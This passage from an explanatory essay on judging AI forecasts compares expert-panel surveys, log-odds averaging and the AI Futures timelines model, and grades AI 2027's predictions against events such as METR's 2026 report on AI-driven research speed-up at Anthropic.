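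A later reviewer of the post thought Kokotajlo was too absolute. The reviewer argued that people also misuse words like "truth" and "capitalism", yet the concepts are still useful, so it would be enough to ask what someone means by "outside view". Kokotajlo called this moderate version very sensible but stood by the stronger one. Who is right makes little difference to a reader of scenarios, because under either rule she has to say which cases she counted and how similar they are. The base rate deserves a lot of weight when there are dozens of close matches, as with construction projects or drug trials, but it is only one argument among others when there are two.

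### What a panel adds

A panel can forecast events that have no reference class. Its members all answer the same question at about the same time. Like other surveys, a panel avoids some of the selection effects in the available scenarios, though the organisers still choose whom to invite, and invitees can decline.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel, whose question about slow, moderate and rapid progress appeared earlier, is the most detailed one on AI. It had 339 experts when Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues published its first results in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025): 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. About 60 superforecasters and over a thousand members of the public answer the same questions. Most of the superforecasters qualified by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in a year of a US government forecasting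 tournament.

Experts spend a median of 44 minutes on each survey. The differences between the expert groups were small, even between economists and people in industry. A median forecast doesn't show how much individual experts disagree or how uncertain each one is. Murphy and colleagues estimate that the disagreement accounts for about half of the variation in the forecasts, and that each expert's own uncertainty accounts for the rest.

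The panel answered a question about AGI between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
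- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system exists. If that happens, the median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

A headline in the institute's summary gives 2050 as the experts' median forecast for AGI, but that forecast is conditional on AGI arriving this century. The experts' median probability for that condition was 80%, so the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is about 80% × 50% = 40%. The overall chance reaches 50% when 62.5% of the conditional probability has accumulated (80% × 62.5% = 50%), which is in roughly 2057, about seven years later than the headline suggests. These figures are approximate because the median answers to the two questions may not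 come from the same person.

Good Judgment, a company that employs superforecasters, makes a similar complaint about another of the institute's summaries. *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objects that a blog post called the superforecasters "bullish" on AI's chances of beating them at forecasting, when the full report was more nuanced. Readers who want to use a panel's number should find the question the panel was answering.

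### Asking the same people twice

Most surveys ask different people each time, so a change in the average may only mean that different people answered. To avoid this, the institute asked the same question in summer 2025 and spring 2026 and compared the answers of the 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times. They rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on Nate Silver's ten-level scale, where level 7 is a technology of the decade, like credit cards, level 8 of the century, like electricity, and level 9 of the millennium, like agriculture.

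| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The changes were small. About three quarters of participants stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15% moved up and 11% moved down by more than one level. The most common answer changed more than the average did. In 2025, 38% of experts considered "technology of the century" the most likely level, and nine months later 53% did.

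A single rise like this could be rational updating, since AI may have done better than the panel expected. But if the average rises again in 2027 and 2028, a reader could reasonably suspect that the panel is adjusting too slowly and raise her own estimate above the panel's.

### How much the wording matters

The largest survey of AI researchers is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues. In late 2023 they questioned 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. Some were asked when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined forecast gave this a 50% chance by 2047. Others were asked the same about every *occupation*, and their combined forecast didn't reach 50% until 2116.

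The survey's forecasts differ by 69 years depending on whether the question asks about tasks or occupations, even though an occupation is a bundle of tasks, and a machine that can do every task better and more cheaply should also be able to do every occupation. A scenario's critics and defenders could therefore quote different dates and both be citing the survey correctly.

Questions about extinction showed a similar pattern. The median researcher gave a 5% chance that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. When the question specified that the outcome would be *caused by people's inability to control advanced AI*, the median was 10%. The second question is narrower, so its answer should be no higher. Different people answered the two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but as in the invasion of Poland example, naming a cause seems to have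 made the outcome easier to believe.

In their RAND review, Sarma and colleagues also warn that survey answers shift with the wording. Definitions can vary even within one source. The institute's spring 2026 summary gives two on the same page: AI that beats the 90th percentile professional and, in a footnote, AI that beats "the top human performance", which is a higher bar. The researchers' date of 2047 is earlier than the panel's 2050, even though the researchers' question also covered physical work and is therefore harder to satisfy. Adding or subtracting a fixed number of years can't correct for these differences, but a reader can compare the two definitions before comparing a scenario's date with a survey's.

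### Forecasts that grant the premise

Readers of *AI 2027* usually want to know how dangerous a world like that would be, but they can't learn this from an overall forecast of AI risk. A panel may give a low figure because its members think fast AI is safe or because they think it is unlikely.

Conditional forecasts separate these. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the institute asked its panel how likely an AI catastrophe was if progress up to 2030 was slow, and how likely it was if progress was rapid. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* counts an event as an AI catastrophe if AI directly causes it and over a tenth of humanity dies within five years. The median experts' answers were:

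| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 |

The institute describes the effect of rapid progress as a roughly fivefold increase. That fits 2050 and 2100, but by 2030 the increase is more than twelvefold.

The rapid column is the relevant comparison for *AI 2027* because it describes AI that can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical work. Earlier, we used invented numbers to get a 38% chance of an AI takeover after a fast takeoff. The panel's estimate of 5% by 2050 is far lower, even though it assumes rapid progress. Someone who holds the 38% estimate therefore can't explain the gap by saying the panel has long timelines. She must disagree with the panel about what happens once powerful AI exists, or about how many takeovers would kill a tenth of humanity, and she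 can look for evidence on those questions.

The same table can show when two people agree more than they think. Suppose both accept the panel's figures for 2050 and, since the summary gives none for moderate progress, assume 2% for that. The first thinks rapid progress has a 50% chance, moderate 30% and slow 20%. Her overall risk is

50% × 5% + 30% × 2% + 20% × 1% = 3.3%

The second assigns 5% to rapid progress, 15% to moderate progress and 80% to slow progress, and gets 1.35%. They could argue about whether AI is dangerous even though they disagree only about how fast it will improve.

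Conditional forecasts don't show that speed itself causes the extra danger. Rapid progress might be more likely in a world with weak regulation, and weak regulation could add to the risk at any speed. The experts' written reasons do say that speed adds to the risk directly, by leaving society less time to adapt. There is also little to check a number like 0.08% against, and few people have a feel for how that probability (1 in 1,250) differs from 1 in 500.

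Readers will be able to check other conditional forecasts sooner. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025, and the panel expects that figure to reach $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. The condition can also be a test result. METR (2025), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran a pilot with the institute in which 8 experts and 10 superforecasters predicted how far AI research would speed up under several hypothetical conditions. If one of those conditions comes true, readers will already have a forecast of the speed-up to expect.

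### How the anchors have done

Collective forecasts have a good record overall. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million settled questions from four forecasting platforms. Events generally happened about as often as the forecasts implied, but forecasts in some highly consequential areas were systematically biased. Forecasters have had particular trouble with AI.

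In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on threats to humanity, with 169 experts and superforecasters. By the time the institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had been settled. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%. Across this and three other tests of AI, superforecasters gave what happened a 9.7% chance on average, and experts 24.6%.

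Panels can also overestimate technology, as they did in another field in the same tournament. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. Experts also expected machines to be removing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air a year, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The true figure was 0.01 million.

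The newer panel's forecasts have had less time to be tested, but one of its long-range questions has already been settled. In August and September 2025, 277 experts estimated the chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics that each carry a million-dollar prize. The median estimate was 60%. A quarter of the experts said less than 30%, and another quarter said more than 81%. On 8 September 2026, less than a year after the survey closed, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented an AI system's proof that the equations for the motion of fluids can break down in finite time. In November the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous of the seven, was also proved with AI. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Zvi, 2026) quotes a comment in which Yudkowsky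 says that, a week earlier, forecasters still expected that result in 2035.

A forecast of 60% for something that happens doesn't look bad. Its Brier score is 0.4² = 0.16, against 0.49 for an expert who said 30% and 0.04 for one who said 81%. The timing was the surprise. If the panel's 60% had been spread evenly, in the sense of an equal chance each year as long as the problems stood, that chance would have been about 6% a year:

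1 − 0.4^(1/15.3) = 5.8%

So the experts favored the correct answer, but on this reading they gave only a 6% chance that the question would be settled within a year. Experts who expected progress to speed up later would have given a lower chance.

The research organisation Epoch AI analysed predictions about AI in 2025 from a different group. Most of the 421 forecasters were fairly junior AI professionals who expected human-level AI soon. They were more likely than most people to overestimate AI, and on some questions they did.

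| Question about the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Score on FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Score on Cybench (professional hacking contests) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

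The forecasters overestimated AI's programming ability and greatly overestimated public worry, but they underestimated revenue by nearly half. Those who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted about as accurately as those who expected it later, so a person's timeline was a poor guide to how far to trust their predictions for the coming year.

In spring 2026, the institute's panel also forecast the length of software task that AI can complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR published a measurement of 3.1 hours. Most of the growth that the median expert had expected over eight months had happened in under three weeks.

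The exact wording of a forecasting question can determine how an event is scored. In June 2026 the median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models. This didn't count because the models had already been released. For a reader who only wanted to know whether governments would intervene, the suspension is closer to a yes than the scoring suggests.

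These results give a reader good reason to distrust a panel that calls some feat of AI in mathematics or programming very unlikely. But they don't justify a blanket adjustment, such as always raising a panel's technology forecasts. The misses in mathematics all point the same way, but they share a cause, so they count for less than the same number of unrelated misses. The results are also much weaker evidence about how AI will affect politics or the death rate. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-range questions had almost no correlation with people's views on the long-term risks, so the scores so far don't help us choose between the optimists and the pessimists.

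### Averaging in log-odds

Suppose a reader has answered the same question as the panel, and thinks there is a 30% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 if progress is rapid. The panel says 5%. She thinks the panel knows things she doesn't, but she isn't ready to give up her own reasons.

She could take the plain average, 17.5%. With small probabilities, though, the plain average nearly ignores the lower number. If one person says 10% and another says 0.08%, it comes to about 5%, and would hardly change if the second person had said 0.0001%. Averaging the logarithms of the odds treats going from 0.1% to 1% as about as big a step as going from 1% to 9%. For a probability p, the log-odds are

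L = ln(p / (1 − p))

With a weight of w on her own figure, the combined value is

L = w × L(own) + (1 − w) × L(panel)

and the formula for turning it back into a probability is p = 1 / (1 + e^(−L)).

Her 30% has log-odds of −0.85, and the panel's 5% has −2.94. Their equally weighted average is −1.90, which converts to a probability of 13%. She can get the same result without logarithms by multiplying the two odds, 3/7 and 1/19, taking the square root to get 0.15, and dividing that by 1.15.

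| Weight on her own figure | Combined probability |
|---|---|
| One third | 10% |
| One half | 13% |
| Two thirds | 18% |

Averaging log-odds has the opposite weakness to taking a plain average, because it gives great weight to anyone who is nearly certain. Averaging 10% with one in a million this way gives 0.03%, and an answer of exactly zero can't be averaged at all. Before including an extreme figure, a reader should ask whether the person who gave it has strong enough reasons to justify it.

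### Choosing the weights

Panellists read the same papers and share many errors, so the earlier formula for correlated texts applies to them too. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, a panel of 300 carries about as much information as two independent people. A reader who is about as good as a typical panellist, and whose errors are unrelated to theirs, should then give the panel two thirds of the weight and herself one third, which gives 10% in the example. Counting herself as one more panellist would give her almost no weight. Nobody knows the real correlation, but a third is a reasonable starting point. The 2022 tournament offers evidence that the panel should get the larger share, since the median forecast was more accurate than the typical individual's by about one standard deviation.

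Several things should change the starting weight:

- *The date of the panel's figure.* A forecast from summer 2025 about AI in mathematics was out of date by September 2026. It's better to work out what the panel would probably say now than to average with what it said then.
- *How well the questions match.* If the panel defined the event differently, its figure deserves less weight, or the reader should first answer the panel's version.
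- *The reader's own record.* A few dozen settled questions of the same kind can justify more weight or less.
- *Whether her figure is really her own.* If she had already lowered it from 50% to 30% because of the panel, averaging would count the panel twice. She should use the number she wrote down before looking.

She should also choose the weight before she sees the panel's answer, since afterwards it's easy to find reasons for whichever weight gives a comfortable result.

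Adding more forecasters doesn't always help. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports on a contest between professional forecasters and AI forecasting bots. A team of the ten best bots effectively tied with the professionals, finishing only 0.26 points per question behind, while a team of all 274 bots finished 12.08 points behind. Likewise, a reader who averages her estimate with every public figure's may end up further from the truth than if she had chosen two good panels.

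Readers can now also get an opinion from AI systems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes systems that break a question into parts, search for recent information and combine several models' answers. An ordinary chatbot does much less when asked a quick question. It was probably also trained on the famous scenarios the reader has seen, so its agreement with them is weak evidence.

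Averaging is the wrong method when people have separate evidence for the same conclusion. Suppose two people start at 50%, and each rises to 70% after learning something the other doesn't know. Their average is 70%, but each piece of evidence multiplied the odds by 7/3, so someone who had both would reach odds of 49 to 9, or 84%. If the panel has published its reasons, the reader can check whether they include her own best argument. If they don't, she has some grounds for keeping more of her own view.

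Moving towards a panel can also make a forecast worse. A reader in 2022 who had just finished an excited essay about AI might have given a 40% chance to a gold medal at the Olympiad by 2025. If she had then given two thirds of the weight, in log odds, to the superforecasters' 2.3%, her forecast would have dropped to 7% and her Brier score would have worsened from 0.36 to 0.87. The same rule might still be the best one over hundreds of questions.

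## Checking a scenario against quantitative models and later events

A panel's median forecast doesn't include the reasoning behind it, so a reader who thinks the panellists overlooked something can't change that one assumption and see how the result changes. She can do this with a model-based forecast, which is calculated from stated quantities and equations. The best-known model of AI timelines comes from the *AI 2027* team, and both the model and the scenario are now old enough to compare with events.

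### What a model adds to a story

The simplest of the team's models has three inputs. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, use it to estimate when an *automated coder* will arrive, meaning AI so good at programming that the leading AI company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. They start from coding uplift, which is how many times faster programmers work with AI's help. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so they assume that uplift *minus 1* doubles at a steady rate:

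months to go = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1))

In August 2026, Kokotajlo's median inputs were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. These inputs give a wait of 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, which puts the automated coder in May 2028.

A story could also name May 2028, but the formula shows what the date depends on. The evidence on current uplift was poor. METR's experiment had found between 1.04 and 1.2, and METR thought this was too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees had put their own uplift at about 4, and they may have been flattering the tools. Trying these values gives very different dates:

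| Uplift now | Doubling time | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | 5 months | Spring 2030 |
| 2 | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 4 | 5 months | September 2027 |
| 4 | 3.5 months | May 2027 |

Someone who wants a firmer date should therefore look for better measurements of uplift before arguing about much else.

A model can also produce a range of outcomes. The forecaster gives each input a range, a computer draws values from those ranges thousands of times, and the resulting dates form a distribution. Lifland's August forecast, which combined such simulations with his own judgement, gave an automated coder a 10% chance of arriving by June 2027, a 50% chance by January 2030 and a 90% chance by October 2070. A story with specific dates has no good way to show that its author takes both 2027 and 2070 seriously.

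The spread covers only the uncertainty that the forecaster put in, though. If the equations leave out something important, every run leaves it out.

### The AI Futures Model, step by step

The team's full model is more ambitious. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) goes from trends in AI's abilities to a date for automated coding, and from there to superintelligence. In outline:

1. *Inputs.* The team projects the computing power and human staff of the leading AI project, year by year.
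2. *Effective compute.* This is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software. If a company triples its computing power and better algorithms get twice as much out of each chip, effective compute rises sixfold.
3. *Task length.* The model takes METR's figures for the length of software task that AI can complete, relates them to effective compute and extends the trend.
4. *Automated coding.* The forecaster chooses a task length that would amount to an automated coder, and the model calculates when AI gets there.
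5. *Feedback.* Before that date, AI already does some of the research, which raises effective compute sooner. Two things limit the effect. Researchers need computing power to run experiments, however much help they have, and each improvement is harder to find than the last.
6. *Takeoff.* Once coding is automatic, much depends on how quickly AI acquires *research taste*, the skill of choosing which experiments to run.

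Steps 3 and 4 are easy to try by hand. In April 2026 the record task length at 80% reliability was 1.5 hours, and Kokotajlo had just decided that a task length of one year of work, or about 2,000 hours, would be enough for an automated coder. Going from 1.5 to 2,000 hours takes 10.4 doublings. At his estimate of 4 months per doubling, that would take 42 months, until autumn 2029. His winter settings, three years of work and 5.5 months per doubling, would have led to autumn 2031.

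His own forecasts were earlier than these dates because he expected the doublings to get faster. When he removed that assumption in December 2025 and kept everything else the same, his date for an automated coder became five years later, 2034. With the faster doubling time of recent models, a steady trend gave 2030. Whether the doublings speed up therefore matters about as much as anything in the model, and he wrote that he was quite nervous about relying so heavily on one trend.

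Step 6 has a similar hinge. Call b the time that one doubling of research speed takes, divided by the time the previous doubling took, when AI improves only in research taste. If the first doubling takes six months, five doublings take

6 × (1 + b + b² + b³ + b⁴) months

which is 17 months for b = 0.7, 30 months for b = 1 and 45 months for b = 1.2. The model behind *AI 2027* had a b of about 0.7. In the newer one, with Lifland's settings, the median is 1.2, although b is below 1 in 38% of the simulations and at least as low as the old value in 17%. The real takeoff in the model is faster than b alone suggests, because computing power keeps growing and coding automation contributes something too.

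The forecasters then adjust the model's results by judgement. Lifland raised one result, the chance of getting from automated coding to superintelligence within three years, from 43% to 60%, partly because the model ignores how AI might affect chip-making and the wider economy. Kokotajlo doesn't trust the model very much on timelines, and trusts it even less on takeoff.

### titotal's critique of the earlier model

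The December 2025 model replaced the one that accompanied *AI 2027*. In mid-2025 titotal, the computational physicist whose account of the error in the panel survey appeared earlier, went through the older model's code.

The older model gave a large share of its weight to a curve on which each doubling of task length takes 10% less time than the one before. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the total time for n doublings is

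4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 months

This never exceeds 45 months, however large n gets, so the curve reaches an infinite task length in under four years wherever it starts. titotal pointed out that the starting point and the target therefore hardly matter. We can check this with the two rows below. The first uses the model's real starting point, 15 minutes, and Lifland's target of ten years of work. The second starts from 15 *nanoseconds*, an AI about 60 billion times less capable by this measure.

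| Starting task length | Steady doublings | Each doubling 10% faster |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 234 months | 45 months |

Starting the model from a nearly useless AI delays its forecast by only eight months, so the data about current AI has little effect on the result. titotal also objected that the team had published no equation for the curve, treated the 15-minute and 10% figures as exactly known, and circulated a graph that didn't match a typical run of the model.

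Lifland replied for himself and Kokotajlo. They paid titotal a $500 bounty, agreed that the graph was misleading, and dropped one argument for the faster curve because titotal had shown that it was actually evidence against that curve. But they still concluded that superhuman coders by the end of 2027 were a serious possibility. By then an updated version of the model had medians of 2029 and 2030 but still gave that outcome a roughly 25 to 40% chance, and Lifland thought the chance would stay above 10% even for someone who rejected the faster curve entirely. He also argued that it is better to estimate an important factor than to leave it out because nobody has data on it, and that critics hadn't offered a better model.

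One commenter answered that the settings looked tuned to the authors' intuitions, so the forecast amounted to "smart people feel this is about right". Lifland said he had tried to avoid that but had probably done it to some extent, and he agreed that so many free settings were a reason for distrust. His assessment seems fair, because the forecast relied on the fast curve where it should have relied on evidence. The authors' reply made the conclusion plausible but added no support for the curve.

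In December the AI Futures Project reported more faults that it had found itself. With Lifland's median settings, the date for a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031, and the team broke down the five years:

- about two years because partial automation speeds up research less than the old model assumed (it had neglected diminishing returns, and it contained a bug)
- about one year from new estimates of the settings
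- about one year from slower projected growth in computing power and staff
- about one year from counting the computing power that experiments need

The team attributed only 0.6 of those years to task lengths growing more slowly than expected. Most of the change came from fixes to the model, but a reader who saw the headline "AI 2027 authors push back their timelines" could easily have thought it came from disappointing AI progress.

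### Whose model is it?

A model by a scenario's own authors can show whether their story is consistent with their other beliefs, but it is weak evidence that those beliefs are right. In August 2026 three members of the team published forecasts based on the same equations. Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. The 26-month spread comes entirely from the settings they chose and the adjustments they made afterwards.

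The same applies when a team's own methods agree. By August, Lifland and colleagues had three ways of deciding what an automated coder requires, based on task lengths, coding uplift and AI companies' revenue. All three gave similar dates. This is somewhat encouraging, as the team said, but it counts for less than agreement between independent teams would, because the same people chose the settings for all three methods and the rest of the model was identical.

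The model can still change a forecast, however. In December, Kokotajlo felt strongly that automated coding was less than five years away, but the model's estimate was later. He lengthened his timelines because he thought his intuitions, rather than the model, were probably wrong.

To get a second opinion, a reader needs a model with different premises. Epoch AI, which analysed the forecasts for 2025 described earlier, published one that year, called GATE. The AI Futures Model takes growth in computing power as an input and places the important feedback inside an AI company, whereas GATE models the whole economy. Its investors decide how much to spend on chips and AI research by weighing future output against current consumption. More effective compute automates more of the economy's tasks, which raises output and pays for more chips.

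The two models address different questions, so comparing their dates would be a mistake. They are more useful for checking each other's assumptions. A scenario that needs an enormous build-up of chips assumes that someone will pay for it, and GATE can show under what conditions investors would. The AI Futures Model can show how much might happen in a laboratory before the effects appear in the economy. Both treat effective compute as the main driver of AI's abilities, though, so both will be wrong if something else turns out to be the limit. Neither models a committee's vote or an AI's goals, which decide the endings of *AI 2027*.

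### Four revisions in a year

In the months after *AI 2027* came out, its authors' timelines lengthened, and they have since shortened three times. The dates in the first three rows are median estimates of when an automated coder will arrive.

| Revision | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | The new model |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Faster growth in task lengths |
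| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | Uplift and revenue added as evidence |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027 | The same | METR's report on Anthropic |

In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) attributed the April change mostly to measurements. METR had improved its test, newer models had kept up the fast trend, and both forecasters now thought task lengths were doubling every 4 to 4.5 months instead of every 5.5. Kokotajlo also made a judgement of his own, cutting the task length he required for an automated coder from three years to one because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. If task lengths double every four months, that judgement alone makes his forecast about six months earlier.

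In August the team said its timelines had hardly changed, although Kokotajlo's median had moved by more than half a year. It also said the forecasts assume that companies go as fast as is technically feasible, so a reader who expects regulation or a voluntary slowdown should get later dates from the same model.

The November revision was much bigger and used a later milestone, the *superhuman AI researcher*. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines this roughly as AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the authors, gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. In November all the authors thought it would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before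 2028.

The team's 2025 revisions went in the opposite direction from these three, and a reader who had extrapolated from the 2025 revisions would have made a wrong forecast. This weakens any inference from the three revisions that the team adjusts too slowly and that a reader should have anticipated its changes.

### METR's report on Anthropic

In August 2026 a few METR researchers began an 11-week investigation into how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that they had internal performance data (including some for unreleased models), figures on computing power and staff, surveys, and interviews with about 15 employees. The researchers estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. They were confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain this,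 and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

AP (2026) reported the same day that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers can't check it, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

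If AI caused 80% of a doubling, measured on a logarithmic scale, it contributed a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the team's model, which used Kokotajlo's settings, had given a probability of under 4% for a speed-up that large by November.

Suppose a reader had fully trusted the 4%, and thought that METR had a 60% chance of reporting a figure this high if the speed-up was real and a 10% chance if it wasn't. Her odds would go from 4:96 to 24:96, a probability of 20%. Lifland and colleagues raised their estimate by much more than that, which makes sense only if they had never trusted the model that much or had other evidence. Such evidence was available. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who was surprised that so many people were surprised, points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that six weeks earlier, the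 system card for one of Anthropic's models had included an estimated speed-up of at least 1.5.

He also describes a rival explanation, that progress jumped once with Claude Mythos Preview and otherwise continued at its old rate. One could argue this from the public models alone. It is hard to defend once the unreleased models are included, but outsiders can't test those.

Why a doubling would be so remarkable becomes clearer when one works backwards from it. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, does this. She works at METR but had no part in the report and hadn't seen the redacted material. Progress comes from more computing power as well as better software, so if only software sped up, it had to speed up by more than a factor of two, perhaps two to three. Better software in turn needs both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, and experiments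 don't speed up, then

software speed-up = √(labour speed-up)

so researchers would have to be working four to nine times as fast. Because easy improvements run out sooner when everyone is faster, she guesses that the current figure is nearer ten. Anthropic's staff informally reported about twelve. The match is interesting, but each step rests on a rough assumption, and Anthropic's employees may overestimate.

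Lifland and colleagues updated their forecast by keeping the old model and discarding every run that didn't reach a speed-up of 1.7 in November. The remaining runs had a median of February 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher. This result needs caution because those runs were very unlikely under the model. In the typical one, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026, which readers may not find plausible. Also requiring a speed-up of only 1.2 in May made the dates later. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The team listed possible reasons for the model's failure but couldn't settle on one.

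If METR is right, the December 2025 repairs made the model less accurate, even though they improved its construction. The older version, which contained the bug, had assumed that partial automation would speed up research considerably, and the new team estimate put actual progress five months ahead of *AI 2027* on this measure. titotal's objections to the old curve still hold. But flaws in an argument for an early date don't show that the date is too early, and a reader who moved her forecast to the 2030s because of the critique would have gone too far.

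Mowshowitz (2026) did not adopt the team's new dates. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under", and worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline.

A reader also shouldn't apply the 1.7 to the whole industry. METR investigated only Anthropic, and its estimate was lower once it included other companies' models. The team's November dates are about the leading company, though, so it matters less for them whether other companies are speeding up too.

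### Grading AI 2027

Readers can score a scenario directly if it gives dates and quantities. The usual measure is *pace*, the time it takes to reach some value in the scenario divided by the time it takes in reality. In *AI 2027*, AI companies reach valuations of $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, six months after publication, so the pace on this item was about one third.

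The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), from February, did this for 15 quantities and put the overall pace at about 65%. In July the team revised that to about 75%, and in August it gave a range of 70 to 90%. Here is how some of the items had fared by February:

- *Revenue* ran slightly ahead. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, against a predicted $18 billion.
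- *Computing power* was mostly on pace, though probably no company had done a much larger training run than the one for GPT-4.5.
- *Programming tests* were well behind. The scenario had scores on SWE-bench Verified rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, and the best real score was 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain.
- *AI's contribution to research* was behind, mainly because the team had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping at the start.

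Most of the qualitative predictions were on pace. AI agents were impressive in demonstrations and unreliable in practice, and assistants that order food or plan trips struggled to find users. The race was closer than in the story, with the top American companies within two months of each other rather than three to nine months apart.

The team graded its own predictions, and several of its choices affected the score. It averaged within categories first because 7 of the 15 quantities were about computing power. Averaging the individual quantities would have given 75%, and taking their median would have given 84%. The pace for task lengths was 1.04 if the prediction was a typical run of the team's old model, or 0.66 if it was the graph the team had published, which contained an error. A strict grader would use the graph, since that is what readers saw. On the other hand, the team published its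 spreadsheet, headlined one of the less flattering averages, and marked one of its successes as easy. That passage described companies training models on a written specification of how to behave, which they were already doing when the scenario came out.

Dividing the scenario's timeline by a pace gives new dates. The scenario's takeoff runs through 2027, about 21 to 33 months after publication. At 0.65 times the scenario's pace, it would run from month 32 to month 51, or late 2027 to mid-2029. At 0.9 times, it would run from spring 2027 to spring 2028. These dates assume a constant pace, but the team expected growth in computing power to slow, which moved the first range to mid-2028 to mid-2030. Nine months later, the team thought progress was speeding up.

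August's 70 to 90% and November's "five months ahead" are consistent, because the first averages many quantities and the second concerns only how much AI speeds up progress. The 1.7 is for *all* progress, including the part that comes from more computing power, so it implies a larger speed-up in software. It therefore can't be compared directly with the scenario's 1.9 for the end of 2026, which is how much AI multiplies the speed of *software* research.

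### What a hit is worth

A reader who grades a scenario herself should copy out each prediction as published, with its date, before looking up what happened. It also helps to record how likely people who disagreed with the scenario thought the event was, since self-graders tend to leave this out.

Suppose a reader gives a 20% chance to an account in which AI advances quickly and 80% to one in which it advances slowly. The probabilities in this table are invented, and each row starts again from 20%.

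| Event | Chance if the fast account is right | Chance if the slow account is right | Likelihood ratio | Her 20% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies train models on written specifications | 100% | 100% | 1 | 20% |
| AI agents in 2025 are impressive but unreliable | 90% | 85% | 1.06 | 21% |
| OpenAI's revenue reaches about $18 billion | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 27% |
| AI speeds up a leading company's progress by 1.7 by November 2026 | 30% | 3% | 10 | 71% |

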